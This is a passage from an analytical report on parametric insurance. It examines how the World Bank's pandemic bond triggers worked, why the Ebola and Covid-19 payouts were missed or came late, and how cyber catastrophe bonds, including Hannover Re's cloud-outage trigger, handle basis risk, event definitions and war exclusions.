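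| Time since the outbreak began | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Same |
| Confirmed cases as a share of all cases | Above 20% | Same |
| Growth in eligible countries | Positive | Same |
| Share of principal lost | 16.67% | 100% |

The PEF could receive at most $195.84 million of the headline $425 million for a single coronavirus outbreak. That maximum was 16.67% of the $275 million in Class A plus all of the $150 million in Class B.

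The World Bank says it chose these triggers with WHO, using historical data on each disease. Bennett said the team had tested them against past outbreaks, "looking at when we would have wanted money" and how much. Doug Fullam of AIR warned that this method was limited because the next outbreak was likely to be very different from the last and a trigger could easily be too specific. In these accounts, neither the World Bank nor AIR explained every threshold, so any explanation of several conditions is partly guesswork.

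The death count measured the outbreak's severity. It included deaths in the 77 countries that could receive money and in the roughly 90 middle-income countries that borrow from IBRD. Deaths in China therefore counted towards the threshold, although China could not receive a payout. Deaths in rich countries did not count. Deaths are probably a better basis for a contract than infections, because health services miss many mild cases. But Madhav and colleagues note that public health officials may dislike a trigger that depends on deaths alone, and that it invites bad publicity.

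The bond set a minimum of 250 cases as well as a minimum of 250 deaths. The case count was rolling, so it dropped older cases as time passed. An outbreak that had killed 250 people and then died out would meet the death minimum but not the case minimum, which was presumably the reason for having both.

Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing* (2020), plausibly infers that the 12-week wait may have been a compromise between speed and reliability, because case reports are volatile early in an outbreak and become more stable with time. The rule also made the official start date important, and an epidemic, unlike an earthquake, has no obvious start. For Covid-19, the World Bank confirmed only in March 2020 that the 12-week period had started on 31 December 2019.

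The designers were clearest about the requirement that an outbreak spread internationally. The World Bank described the insurance as protection against fast-growing outbreaks that cross borders, and Madhav and colleagues confirm that it was never meant for a long epidemic inside one country. A serious outbreak in a country the size of the Democratic Republic of the Congo could therefore kill thousands of people without triggering a payout. The threshold of 20 deaths in a second country kept a few exported cases from counting as international spread. According to Alloway, it also led investors to ask whether bodies carried over a border would count.

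The confirmation ratio required laboratory or other official confirmation of more than a fifth of reported cases. It presumably protected investors from losing money over suspected cases that turned out to be something else. Such a rule works against the poorest countries, which have the fewest laboratories. Madhav and colleagues call this "a cruel irony" of triggers that depend on confirmed cases.

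### The growth test

The last condition caused the most trouble. In the World Bank's short description, the total number of cases in IDA and IBRD countries had to be growing at an exponential rate. In the standard textbook form, exponential growth means that the number of new cases at time t is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(r × t)

where N₀ is the starting number and r is the growth rate. New cases rise if r is above zero and fall if it is below. The cumulative total of cases never falls, whatever the epidemic is doing, so a meaningful test has to look at new cases. Meenan describes the PEF's test as one for an acceleration of newly reported cases over a 12-week period, after some cleaning and smoothing of the WHO data.

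AIR ran the calculation for one week at a time. It also needed data from the following week, and it published the result three days after that second week ended. Together with the initial 12 weeks, this meant AIR could confirm a coronavirus payout no earlier than about 100 days after the outbreak began.

The choice of countries mattered as much as the formula. Suppose that a virus starts in one large eligible country, which brings it under control, and then spreads to 50 others:

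| Weeks | New cases in the first country | New cases in the other 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 4–6 | 30,000 | 60 | 30,060 |
| 7–9 | 6,000 | 900 | 6,900 |
| 10–12 | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation is much simpler than AIR's. In the last three weeks, new cases in the 50 other countries are six times as high as in the three weeks before, but the total is down 13%. A trend line through all 12 weeks also slopes downwards. On either measure, the outbreak would fail a growth test just as it was becoming a pandemic, because one country's early success would hide the growth everywhere else.

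China's case numbers had much the same effect on the real calculation. *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle to Trigger*, published in 2020 by the credit rating agency DBRS Morningstar, predicted that the outbreak would pass the test only in late May, once most of the effect of China's stabilising case numbers had dropped out of the 12-week window. AIR found positive growth for the week beginning 31 March, about two months earlier than predicted.

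### Ebola, flu and the other diseases

The trigger differed by disease. For Ebola and other filoviruses, the Class B payout rose in steps with the number of confirmed deaths. The first step, at 250 deaths, paid 30% of the principal, or $45 million including the swaps. A later step paid 60%, or $90 million, and according to Artemis, an outbreak with almost 1,400 confirmed deaths would have reached it. An outbreak also had to cause at least 20 deaths in each of two countries and pass a growth test.

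Stepped payouts suit a disease that tends to spread over months. The PEF could have received a first payment while containment was still possible, and more if containment failed. But 250 deaths is late for a first payment. Guinea had 29 deaths when it made its first report in 2014.

For pandemic flu, which only Class A covered, the main threshold was 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. The designers considered flu so contagious that they counted cases anywhere in the world, including rich countries. If they had done the same for coronaviruses, an epidemic in Europe or the United States would have helped meet the growth test.

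All the numbers came from WHO reports. WHO was the best available source, with established reporting procedures and links to every government, but it was less independent than the agencies that supplied data for the storm and earthquake bonds. It gets most of its figures from governments, including those that stood to receive the money. It was also one of the organisations through which the PEF could spend a payout.

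A government's interest in a payout is not necessarily bad for public health. One of the expert panels that reviewed the Ebola response suggested using insurance to reward countries for reporting outbreaks early, since many fear that doing so will lose them trade and tourism. Madhav and colleagues think a possible payout could encourage countries to look harder for cases. This could be a problem for investors, because the modeller would have set the price assuming weaker surveillance. But they think countries are unlikely to do this in practice, since good surveillance costs a lot compared with the modest sums such schemes pay.

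### Why the trigger was so complex

The prospectus was 386 pages long. Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades and became one of the PEF's main critics, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be convoluted and complex to reduce the probability" of a payout. Jonas also thought they had to be late for the same reason.

This is partly right as arithmetic. When a contract requires several conditions at once, adding another can lower the probability of a payout but cannot raise it. Suppose one in five outbreaks that met every other Class B condition would have failed the growth test, and the average payout was the same whether or not they failed it. Without the test, the expected loss would have been 9.7% instead of 7.74%. At the same multiple of expected loss, the premium would have risen from 11.5% to 14.4%, adding about $4.3 million a year on $150 million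 of cover.

But the donors would have paid that $4.3 million, and investors would have received it. A rarer payout doesn't benefit investors if the premium falls in proportion. Meenan also thinks that cost probably influenced the decision to include the growth test, in which case the sponsor had an interest in making a payout less likely. Kim later defended the PEF by saying that its money was insufficient but was the most the World Bank could raise at the time, which also suggests that cost affected the design. With a fixed budget for premiums, the designers could buy a large amount of cover that rarely paid or a smaller amount that paid more often.

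Meenan thinks investors probably did not demand the growth test. The PEF was the first bond of its kind, so investors had no precedent for expecting one. The test also made the bond harder to understand, which gave them a reason to ask for a higher premium. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum, which bought some of the bonds, complained that the reporting was complex and said that investors in this market had never before looked at how WHO responds to pandemics.

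Madhav and colleagues give investors a larger role. They suggest that investors may have wanted indisputable evidence of an emergency, and that the growth test may have shown that an outbreak was still getting worse, so the money would still be needed when it arrived. They also suspect that the designers wanted to reassure a market that was sceptical of a new product. Like Meenan, they present these explanations as possibilities, because the negotiations were private. The strong demand for the bonds shows that investors liked the contract at that price, but it doesn't explain why the growth test was included, because investors never had the chance to bid on a version without it.

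Jonas's explanation is also weak because it treats a strict trigger and a complex one as the same thing. To make payouts rare, the designers could simply have raised the death threshold and left out the growth test, and anyone with access to WHO's reports could then have followed the count. The complexity seems to have come more from how much one contract had to cover. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re, which structured the deal with Munich Re, recalled that its scope "got considerably broader" during the design work. The final contract had five groups of diseases beyond flu, different death thresholds, two lists of countries and a test of whether the outbreak was still growing. Meenan advises later designers to start with something simple and add to it, since working backwards from the limits of what is feasible is much riskier.

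Outsiders struggled to apply the trigger. Euromoney published an account of the conditions on 4 March 2020 and had to correct or extend it three times in the following week, partly because the World Bank was still issuing clarifications. Madhav and colleagues found that the documentation and data for the growth calculation were not accessible enough for others to replicate it quickly. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reports that just before AIR published its first result in April 2020, one asset manager that owned the bonds calculated that they would pay out, while another owner thought that growth was still too slow.

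## What the pandemic bond paid, when and at what cost

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had two Ebola outbreaks in 2018, about a year after investors bought the pandemic bonds. The first was small. The second began in North Kivu, a province on the Ugandan border, lasted until 2020 and killed almost 2,300 people. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

By December 2018, the North Kivu outbreak had caused enough confirmed deaths for a first payment of $45 million from Class B, and by June 2019 enough for $90 million. But the insurance window paid nothing, because the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Madhav and colleagues report that four people died in Uganda after a family crossed the border in June 2019 to seek treatment.

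Sixteen more deaths in Uganda would have met that condition, although the outbreak would still have had to pass the growth test. The DRC needed the money just as much whether or not its neighbour stopped the virus, yet Uganda's success in stopping it may have kept tens of millions of dollars from the Congolese response. Ritchie and Plant add in the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* that more people may have died in Uganda than were officially counted.

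Madhav and colleagues think critics of the trigger are objecting to the wrong thing. The insurance was never meant to cover an epidemic in a single country, so the real dispute is about which epidemics to insure. This argument is a fair defence of the people who wrote the trigger, but a weaker defence of the World Bank, whose president had promised money at the first case of Ebola. According to Alloway, a promotional video also claimed that the PEF could have saved thousands of lives in 2014.

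According to the World Bank, the cash window paid $11.4 million for the first 2018 outbreak and $50 million for the second, a total of $61.4 million. The money went to WHO and UNICEF at the Congolese government's request. It came directly from donors, so it would have been available without any bonds. In Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, Mukesh Chawla, the World Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, defended the bonds as part of a system for early, rapid funding. By then the second outbreak was a year old and had killed more than 1,800 people, and the bonds had not paid, so his description fitted the cash window much better than the bonds.

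### Covid-19, from the first report to the last transfer

The bonds' second test began on 31 December 2019, when China told WHO about a new virus.

| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Official start of the outbreak | 0 |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international health emergency | 30 |
| 27 February | Iran reports 26 deaths, more than the 20 required in a second country | 58 |
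| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic | 71 |
| 23 March | The 12-week waiting period ends | 83 |
| 9 April | AIR's first report finds that the growth test has not been met | 100 |
| 16 April | AIR's second report finds that it has, as of 31 March | 107 |
| 27 April | The Steering Body divides the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money reaches its recipients | 274 |

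The bond's trigger was met 11 weeks after WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. Madhav and colleagues put the gap at about five weeks because they date the declaration to 11 March.

Covid-19 had killed about 100,000 people worldwide when AIR reported that the bond's payout conditions had not been met. Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* attributes the failure to a design that depended on poor countries' ability to report their cases. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* attributes it to falling case numbers in China, which outweighed the growth in other eligible countries. The second explanation fits the numbers better. China had reported more than 78,000 cases by late February, while the PEF's beneficiary countries together had only 4,653 at the end of March. Even if those countries had found twice as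 many cases, the total would have changed little.

A week later, the same test produced the opposite result. Meenan warns against taking this as proof that the trigger worked, because the bonds might easily not have paid out if new cases had followed a slightly different path. There was also little time left, as the bonds would mature on 15 July unless the World Bank extended them.

### Where the nine months went

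| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 31 December to 23 March | 83 days |
| Waiting for positive growth | 23 to 31 March | 8 days |
| Calculation | 31 March to 16 April | 16 days |
| Allocation | 16 to 27 April | 11 days |
| Transfers | 27 April to 30 September | 156 days |

The growth test drew the most criticism, but it accounts for about three and a half of the 15 weeks before the trigger, and the waiting period accounts for nearly all of the rest. Without the growth test, AIR could have confirmed the payout soon after 23 March, but the bond did not trigger until 16 April. Only the last week of that delay, from 9 to 16 April, came from failing the test the first time. The effects of the two rules may be hard to separate, since the growth calculation used 12 weeks of data.

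Without either rule, the bond might have paid at the end of February. China's deaths had already passed the thresholds for both classes (250 for Class B and 2,500 for Class A), and Iran's had passed 20 by the Iranian government's count, though the contract used WHO's figures. Investors seem to have thought a payout was almost certain. According to Artemis, by 2 March some dealers were seeking bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for the Class B bonds, down from about 50 cents the week before. AIR confirmed the loss more than six weeks later.

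Ritchie and Plant point out that once a payout looked inevitable, the World Bank could spend its own money without waiting for AIR and let the bond reimburse it. The Bank did commit billions to the poorest countries before the trigger. But in that case the bond insured the Bank's budget and did not affect how soon anyone received help.

More than half of the nine months came after the trigger. The terms required the swap counterparties to pay within five business days, and the bonds' share was due on the next interest date, 15 May. The Bank had said transfers could start in early May, but the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) reports that countries had to wait until mid-May. The final transfers took until the end of September.

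A simpler trigger would not have shortened this stage. Jamaica's hurricane bond has one beneficiary, while the PEF had to serve 64 countries through WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and four other accredited organisations. The Steering Body based each country's share on its population and reported cases, and gave extra weight to fragile states. Each share had to be between $1 million and $15 million, and the average was about $3.1 million. Countries spent the money on protective equipment, testing, hospital beds and oxygen, among other things. Daniel Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, thinks the PEF should have prepared for this stage before any outbreak. In *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, he criticises it for arranging money without making sure that governments had plans to spend it.

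The World Bank's ordinary lending paid out faster. *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that the first of the Bank's new health projects paid out in April 2020 and that all those approved had made a first payment by the end of May. Some countries had money from repurposed projects by March. The report called the PEF's funding "small and not rapid".

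The payout was arguably not late for the countries it was meant to help. When the trigger was met on 31 March, the beneficiary countries had 0.62% of the world's reported cases. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* argues from this figure that the design was meant to deliver money just as the outbreak was getting worse in those countries. But the low share partly reflects a lack of tests, and Meenan notes that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so the virus had already spread to most of the beneficiaries. None of the money arrived until at least a month after 31 March.

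A delay of months matters because outbreaks grow. Ritchie and Plant cite WHO estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million the month after that. Those figures are rough, but a fixed sum clearly buys much less containment in the fourth month than in the first.

### How the payout came to $195.84 million

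Covid-19 cost investors the most that the contract allowed for a coronavirus, about one-sixth of Class A and all of Class B.

| | Bonds | Swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 16.67% × $225m = $37.5m | 16.67% × $50m = $8.34m | $45.84m |
| Class B | 100% × $95m = $95m | 100% × $55m = $55m | $150m |
| Both classes | $132.5m | $63.34m | $195.84m |

Madhav and colleagues describe this as a full payout from Class A, but it was Class B that paid in full. A full payout from Class A alone would have been $275 million.

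The contract's cap on Class A meant that investors would keep $229 million of the $425 million in cover however many people the virus killed. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of four schemes for financing outbreak response, cites a critic, Zhu, who regards this as a basic inefficiency because a full-blown coronavirus pandemic could never use the whole sum. But a lower cap reduces the expected loss and therefore the premium, so donors were not charged for the capped part as if it covered coronaviruses. The stronger complaint is that the publicized figure of $425 million was more than twice what the PEF could receive for a pandemic like Covid-19.

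### What donors paid

According to the World Bank, donors paid $107.2 million in premiums. Other published figures measure different things. In *Will the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility create a global market?*, Clarke and Joanne Meusz put the amount provided for the insurance window by Japan, Germany and the World Bank's own fund for poor countries at $114.5 million. Alloway reports that investors earned $96 million in interest on the bonds, which appears to leave out the swaps and include ordinary interest on the principal. The Bretton Woods Project says in *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* that investors had received $114.5 million by mid-2019, which cannot be right if premiums for the whole term were $107.2 million.

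The payout was $88.6 million more than the premiums, so the PEF got back $1.83 for each dollar that donors paid. But this happened because a pandemic struck in the third year of a three-year contract. The expected losses from the previous section show what the cover was worth when donors bought it:

Class A: 3.57% × $275 million = $9.8 million a year

Class B: 7.74% × $150 million = $11.6 million a year

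Both classes over three years: 3 × $21.4 million = about $64 million

Donors therefore paid about $1.67 for each dollar of expected payout. If they had bought the same cover for 100 separate three-year terms, and AIR's model was right, they would have paid about $10.7 billion and received about $6.4 billion. In roughly 74 of those terms, Class B would have paid nothing.

Ritchie and Plant compare the payout to a lottery win, which does not show that the ticket was a good bet. The Covid-19 payout is only weak evidence that AIR's probabilities were too low, because AIR had already estimated about a one in four chance that Class B would pay out during the term. If the probabilities were too low, the cover was a better buy than it looked.

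Tacheva and colleagues cite an estimate by the campaign group Global Health Advocates that the insurance window cost $39 million a year, including fees, for expected cover of $20 million, an expected loss of $19 million a year. That loss does not prove the insurance was bad value. Households with fire insurance also pay more than they expect to get back, because they could not afford to replace the house. Whether the PEF's premiums were worth paying depends on who would have borne the cost of an outbreak without the bonds, and whether they could have afforded it.

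### Could the World Bank have borne the risk itself?

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and World Bank chief economist, thought the Bank could obviously bear the cost itself. In a February 2020 email that Alloway quotes, he called the PEF "a dumb idea" and compared it to "me insuring my toaster". Ritchie and Plant give figures that support this view. In eight of the previous nine years, the Bank's total disbursements had risen or fallen by more than $430 million, roughly the PEF's entire cover. Borrowing cost the Bank almost nothing at the time, and one rating agency thought it could double its debt without harming its credit rating. It therefore had no obvious need to pay $36 million a year to avoid a cost of that size.

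Jonas, the former World Bank economist, likewise argues that governments should borrow before they buy insurance. The Bank already had billions of dollars in emergency funds for poor countries. In *Pandemic bonds* (2019), published in *Nature* during the North Kivu outbreak, Jonas proposed spending more on surveillance and diagnosis as an alternative, citing World Bank analyses that put the returns on basic human and animal health systems in poor countries at 25% to 88% a year. By Jonas's tally in the same article, which Tacheva and colleagues repeat, the PEF had paid about $75.5 million in premiums, while people fighting outbreaks had received $31 million.

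Clarke's reply is the best one, that being able to pay is different from being committed to pay. Over the previous decade, the Bank's Crisis Response Window, its existing emergency fund for poor countries, had taken an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to pay out any money. The United States suspended its contributions to WHO in the middle of the pandemic. A signed insurance contract is safe from such decisions. Clarke and Meusz add that donors prefer to pay for disasters they can see, so raising $114.5 million for a pandemic that might never happen was an achievement. Without the PEF, some of that money might not have gone to outbreaks.

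This reply works better for insurance in general than for these bonds. In 2020 the Bank acted without a contract requiring it to. It planned to spend up to $160 billion over 15 months, more than 800 times the PEF payout, and its first new projects paid out before the bonds did. A binding commitment would be most useful in the early weeks of an outbreak that rich countries are ignoring, as they did in Guinea in 2014. But the bonds' thresholds would have prevented payment that early, so the PEF could have helped only through its cash window.

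Donors could also have put the $107.2 million of premiums into the cash window. The PEF would then have had about $89 million less for Covid-19. In the more likely case of three years without a qualifying pandemic, it would have had $107.2 million more. That money would have been available within days of a decision, for any outbreak the Steering Body chose, and the PEF could have kept whatever it did not spend. Insurance would still have been the better choice for donors who mainly wanted the largest possible sum in the worst case, but the World Bank had promoted the PEF for its speed.

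Clarke and Meusz trace part of this confusion to the PEF's two official objectives, which were to provide emergency money and to help create a global market for pandemic insurance. The PEF could have met both even if it overpaid for its cover. Clarke and Meusz would have dropped the second objective. The designers would then have had to explain why insurance was better than a larger cash fund.

### Did investors get too good a deal?

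Brim and Wenham (2019) argue in *Pandemic emergency financing facility* that the scheme served private interests at the expense of global health security. They tested the trigger against past outbreaks, and the Bretton Woods Project reports that only two of 60 would have led to a payout: Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in 2014 to 2016.

The bonds were never meant to cover most outbreaks, so the finding that they would have paid out for only two of 60 is weak evidence against them. Two payouts between 2006 and the bonds' sale in 2017 would have been about one every five or six years, nearly twice as often as AIR's model implied for Class B. The finding is stronger evidence against the World Bank's description of the PEF, since a fund that would have missed 58 outbreaks was poorly suited to stopping them early.

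Investors' returns do not look excessive either. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re told Alloway that critics of the premium should remember that it reflects the risk. The bonds' multiples, which were low even by 2026 standards, support him. Bond investors collected $96 million in interest and lost $132.5 million of principal. Over nearly three years, Class B holders earned about 32 cents in premium on each dollar and lost the whole dollar, while Class A holders earned about 21 cents and lost 17.

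The lottery argument applies to investors as well. The fact that they lost money in 2020 does not prove that the bonds were a bad investment for them or good value for donors. When they bought the bonds, investors could expect to earn 3 or 4 percentage points a year more than on a safe asset, after average losses. That is a fair price for a new and poorly understood risk. But donors could have spent that money on health, so buying the insurance may have been a mistake even if the price was reasonable by market standards.

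Susan Erikson, a professor of health sciences at Simon Fraser University in Canada, has an objection that would apply even if the bonds had paid promptly and cheaply. *Global health futures?* (Erikson, 2019) treats the PEF as an example of financial products that could fund health aid while giving investors a chance to make money. Erikson told Alloway that such products could shift responsibility for public health from governments to financiers. The PEF is only a mild case of this, because governments paid all the premiums and the World Bank's ordinary funds were many times larger. But if a donor substitutes a bond for its own emergency spending, the people at risk depend on the wording of a trigger they did not help write.

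### The end of the PEF

The World Bank had planned a second round, and in April 2019 it was looking for a modelling firm to work on "PEF 2.0". A year later, Ritchie and Plant still expected it to renew the insurance in May 2020, and advised against it. The Bank had shelved the plan by early July, according to press reports cited in Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* (2020), and a Bank spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0". Alloway found that the Bank had announced its decision not to issue more bonds by adding one line to its website. The bonds matured on 15 July 2020, and the PEF closed on 30 April 2021.

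The Bank did not explain its decision. The Bretton Woods Project took it as a sign that the Bank agreed with Summers, who had also called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake". That may be right, but renewal would have been difficult anyway. After a payout, donors would probably have faced higher premiums for a product that the press had attacked for months. Dirk Schmelzer, whose fund had held some of the bonds, said the fund would probably have bought a new series that excluded Covid-19, partly because a severe pandemic also hurts financial markets.

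Several people in the insurance industry wanted to repair the design. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re said that a first attempt is never perfect and that "the second time will be better". He and Kraut argued that the PEF had produced risk models that later deals could reuse. The trade magazine GlobalCapital agreed in *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end*. Clarke wanted a much simpler scheme that would pay small sums early and often, and accepted that this would cost more. Lawyers at Brown Rudnick suggested dropping the automatic trigger and letting altruistic investors vote on whether to give up their principal. This would simplify the contract but remove the certainty of payment that Clarke thinks makes insurance worth buying.

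The Bank instead set up a fund for health emergencies that Clarke described as smaller and less ambitious than the PEF. *Is a new fund really the answer to the next pandemic?* (Ravelo, 2024) reports a pandemic finance expert's view that the PEF's closure left a gap in money for outbreak response, but that existing schemes could expand to fill it. In 2020, Clarke and Meusz called for an independent evaluation of the PEF's first three years. Five years later, Madhav and colleagues wrote that a thorough assessment would still need an independent evaluation.

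## Cyber catastrophe bonds, the nearest existing market

Since January 2023, five insurers and reinsurers have used catastrophe bonds to cover cyber attacks and large computer failures. These disasters resemble an AI disaster more closely than a hurricane does, because people cause them, through attacks or mistakes, and software can spread them across countries and industries within hours. Thousands of firms depend on the same few suppliers, so one supplier's failure can lead to claims from all of them. Having customers in many countries therefore protects a cyber insurer much less than it protects an insurer of storms or earthquakes.

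The record of cyber losses is also short. In *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, Pain (2024) explains that most cyber claims are small and that very large losses have been too rare to show how likely they are. A longer record may not solve this, because the odds keep changing as attackers and defenders learn. But firms can usually limit the damage by restoring their data and systems after an attack, and the big cloud companies run their services differently in different regions, which may stop an outage from spreading worldwide.

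Insurers wanted new capital because cyber insurance was growing fast. Premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $15 billion in 2023. Insurers pass on around half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% for property and liability insurance. Ten reinsurers reportedly provide more than 80% of the cover. Pain cites an estimate that it would take about five times as much capital to support even cautious growth forecasts.

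### From $45 million to $1.2 billion

Beazley, a London insurer that specialises in cyber risk, sponsored the first of these bonds. According to Locke Lord's *A new type of ILS investment* (2023), the bond raised $45 million for one year, and investors would cover Beazley's losses above $300 million from any single event. Beazley sold two more tranches that year.

These were private deals with a few investors, who could comment on the design but could not easily resell the bonds. Later in 2023 the market moved to bonds issued under Rule 144A, a US regulation that lets large institutions trade securities among themselves. This brought in more buyers, since some European funds can invest only in securities they can resell.

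| Date | Sponsor | Amount | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2023 | Beazley (three private tranches) | $81.5m | Indemnity |
| November 2023 | AXIS | $75m | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Chubb | $150m | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Beazley | $140m | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50m | Industry loss |
| Spring 2024 | Hannover Re (private) | $13.75m | Parametric |
| May 2024 | Beazley | $160m | Indemnity |
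| September 2024 | Beazley | $210m | Indemnity |
| Spring 2025 | Hannover Re (private) | $20m | Parametric |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150m | Indemnity, total for the year |
| December 2025 | Beazley | $300m | Indemnity |
| March 2026 | Hannover Re (private) | $35m | Parametric |

The $300 million bond, PoleStar Re 2026-1, is the largest so far. Beazley closed the deal in December 2025, and it runs to the end of 2028. Its three classes have expected losses between 0.82% and 2.05% a year. Beazley first sought $200 million, then raised that target twice while the premium fell, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*.

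Outstanding Rule 144A cyber bonds grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. But the 2025 total includes $415 million from the four two-year bonds issued in late 2023. If all four matured on schedule around January 2026, about $820 million remained, or just over 1% of the whole catastrophe bond market.

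No new Rule 144A cyber bond appeared in the first eight months of 2026 (Evans 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). The rating agency S&P attributed this to plentiful ordinary reinsurance (Willard 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). Strong demand for Beazley's bond a few months earlier fits that explanation and suggests that the market was short of sponsors rather than investors. Beazley returned on 23 November to seek at least $200 million (Evans 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Much of that would probably replace its May 2024 bond, whose term runs to about the end of the year.

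### Why most sponsors chose indemnity

Sponsors had issued 14 cyber bonds by March 2026, counting Beazley's private tranches separately. Ten of them have indemnity triggers, and those ten raised just over 90% of the money. Insurers usually prefer indemnity triggers for hurricane bonds too, but cyber sponsors had fewer alternatives.

Only Swiss Re has used an industry loss trigger, based on an estimate from the data firm PERILS. Pain notes that such indices are new for cyber and have no strong record of reliability. Cyber policies also vary far more than home insurance policies, so two insurers of the same size could have very different losses from the same event, and the industry total would be a poor guide to either insurer's losses.

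Basis risk, the chance that the payout won't match the loss, can hurt a sponsor even if no disaster happens, because it affects how regulators, accountants and rating agencies treat the cover. Beazley wanted its first bond to be broadly comparable to the reinsurance it already bought, which was another reason to use an indemnity trigger. It is also hard to see what a general parametric cyber trigger would measure. Central pressure is a rough guide to the strength of any hurricane, but a ransomware attack, a data theft and a faulty update have no common measure of severity.

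Bury (2023) reported in *First cyber bond illuminates ILS challenges but next steps in motion* that some investors looked favourably on parametric triggers, which don't require them to rely on policies they can't inspect.

Beazley dealt with this partly by disclosing more than usual. Investors in its first Rule 144A bond received results from two modelling firms, RMS and CyberCube, which both had Beazley's detailed underwriting data. Sponsors of property bonds rarely offer a second model. A second model is a useful check on one firm's errors, but both firms work from the same short history, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two hurricane models.

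### Hannover Re's cloud-outage trigger

Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, avoided the problem of a common unit by covering only one kind of failure. Its Cumulus Re bonds pay out if a major cloud service stops working for long enough. Cloud companies rent out computing power from groups of data centres called regions. A long failure in an important region could stop thousands of businesses at once, and the bonds protect Hannover Re against the claims that would follow.

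Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* describes the trigger of the 2024 and 2025 bonds. The contract listed the cloud providers, services and US regions it covered, and could pay only if an outage of those services lasted more than 24 hours. Hannover Re changed the waiting time for the 2026 bond but has not published the new figure.

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells outage insurance, measures the outage. According to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), the 2026 bond covers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in major regions of the United States and the European Union. The bond sorts these regions into three tiers by potential exposure, each with its own payout formula. The tiers serve much the same purpose as the boxes in Jamaica's bond.

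The data source is less reassuring than in Jamaica's case, where a government agency measures the storm and a separate firm does the calculation. Parametrix designed the Cumulus Re trigger, modelled the risk, runs the private monitoring system and acts as calculation agent. Any customer can tell when a cloud region is completely down, but services often fail partially, and an outsider would struggle to check whether a partial failure counted or exactly when it ended. Nobody has accused Parametrix of bias, and it would lose business if investors stopped trusting its figures. Still, there would be nothing like the five seismological sources in Chile's contract to check a disputed outage against.

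The waiting time creates basis risk. Businesses' cyber policies usually start to cover an interruption after 4 to 12 hours. If a cloud region failed for 20 hours, a business with an 8-hour waiting period could claim, and Hannover Re might have to pay part of many such claims, but the 2024 and 2025 bonds would have paid nothing. According to Parametrix, all three cloud companies had a significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025, and none of these outages triggered the bond.

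A long waiting time keeps the bond cheap and limits it to rare events, as a low air-pressure threshold does for a hurricane bond. The design could probably be adapted to an outage at an AI provider. But it works because an outage is easy to define, and most other cyber losses, such as stolen data, don't have such a clear start and end.

### What counts as one event, and as war

Most cyber bonds cover losses "per occurrence", which means that only losses from a single event count towards the attachment point. For a hurricane, this is fairly simple. For malicious software, it can decide the whole payout. Suppose a bond covers $140 million of an insurer's losses above $500 million, and the same software strikes in two waves three weeks apart:

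| | First wave | Second wave | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract treats them as one event | $350m | $300m | $140m |
| The contract treats them as two events | $350m | $300m | $0 |

These numbers are invented, but real contracts face the same problem. Pain explains that contracts define an event by the kinds of incident and damage they include and by time limits. An hours clause, which reinsurers also use for storms, sets the period over which an insurer can add up losses. This works well for a cloud outage but less well for an attack that may go unnoticed in some companies' systems for months.

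The definitions also vary from deal to deal, and much of the wording is confidential. Locke Lord notes that Beazley marketed its first bond under a non-disclosure agreement. Chubb's late 2025 bond adds up losses over a year, so it should matter less whether two waves of an attack count as one event. However, several medium-sized incidents could together cost its investors money.

War is harder to exclude with a definition. Cyber policies usually exclude attacks that a state directs or controls, and most also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. An indemnity bond reimburses the insurer for claims it pays, so investors should not bear losses that the policies exclude. But insurers don't all use the same wording or agree on what counts as critical infrastructure.

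The war exclusion also depends on who was responsible, which may take years to establish or never be known. If a criminal group with ties to an intelligence agency released a destructive program, a government might blame the agency while a court found the evidence too weak. The insurers would then owe the claims, and bondholders could lose principal on an attack they thought the policies excluded. Pain reports that investors worry about this kind of dispute. Chile's bond also had to exclude a human cause, a nuclear explosion near the epicentre, but that is much easier to identify than the author of a computer virus.

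### CrowdStrike as a test

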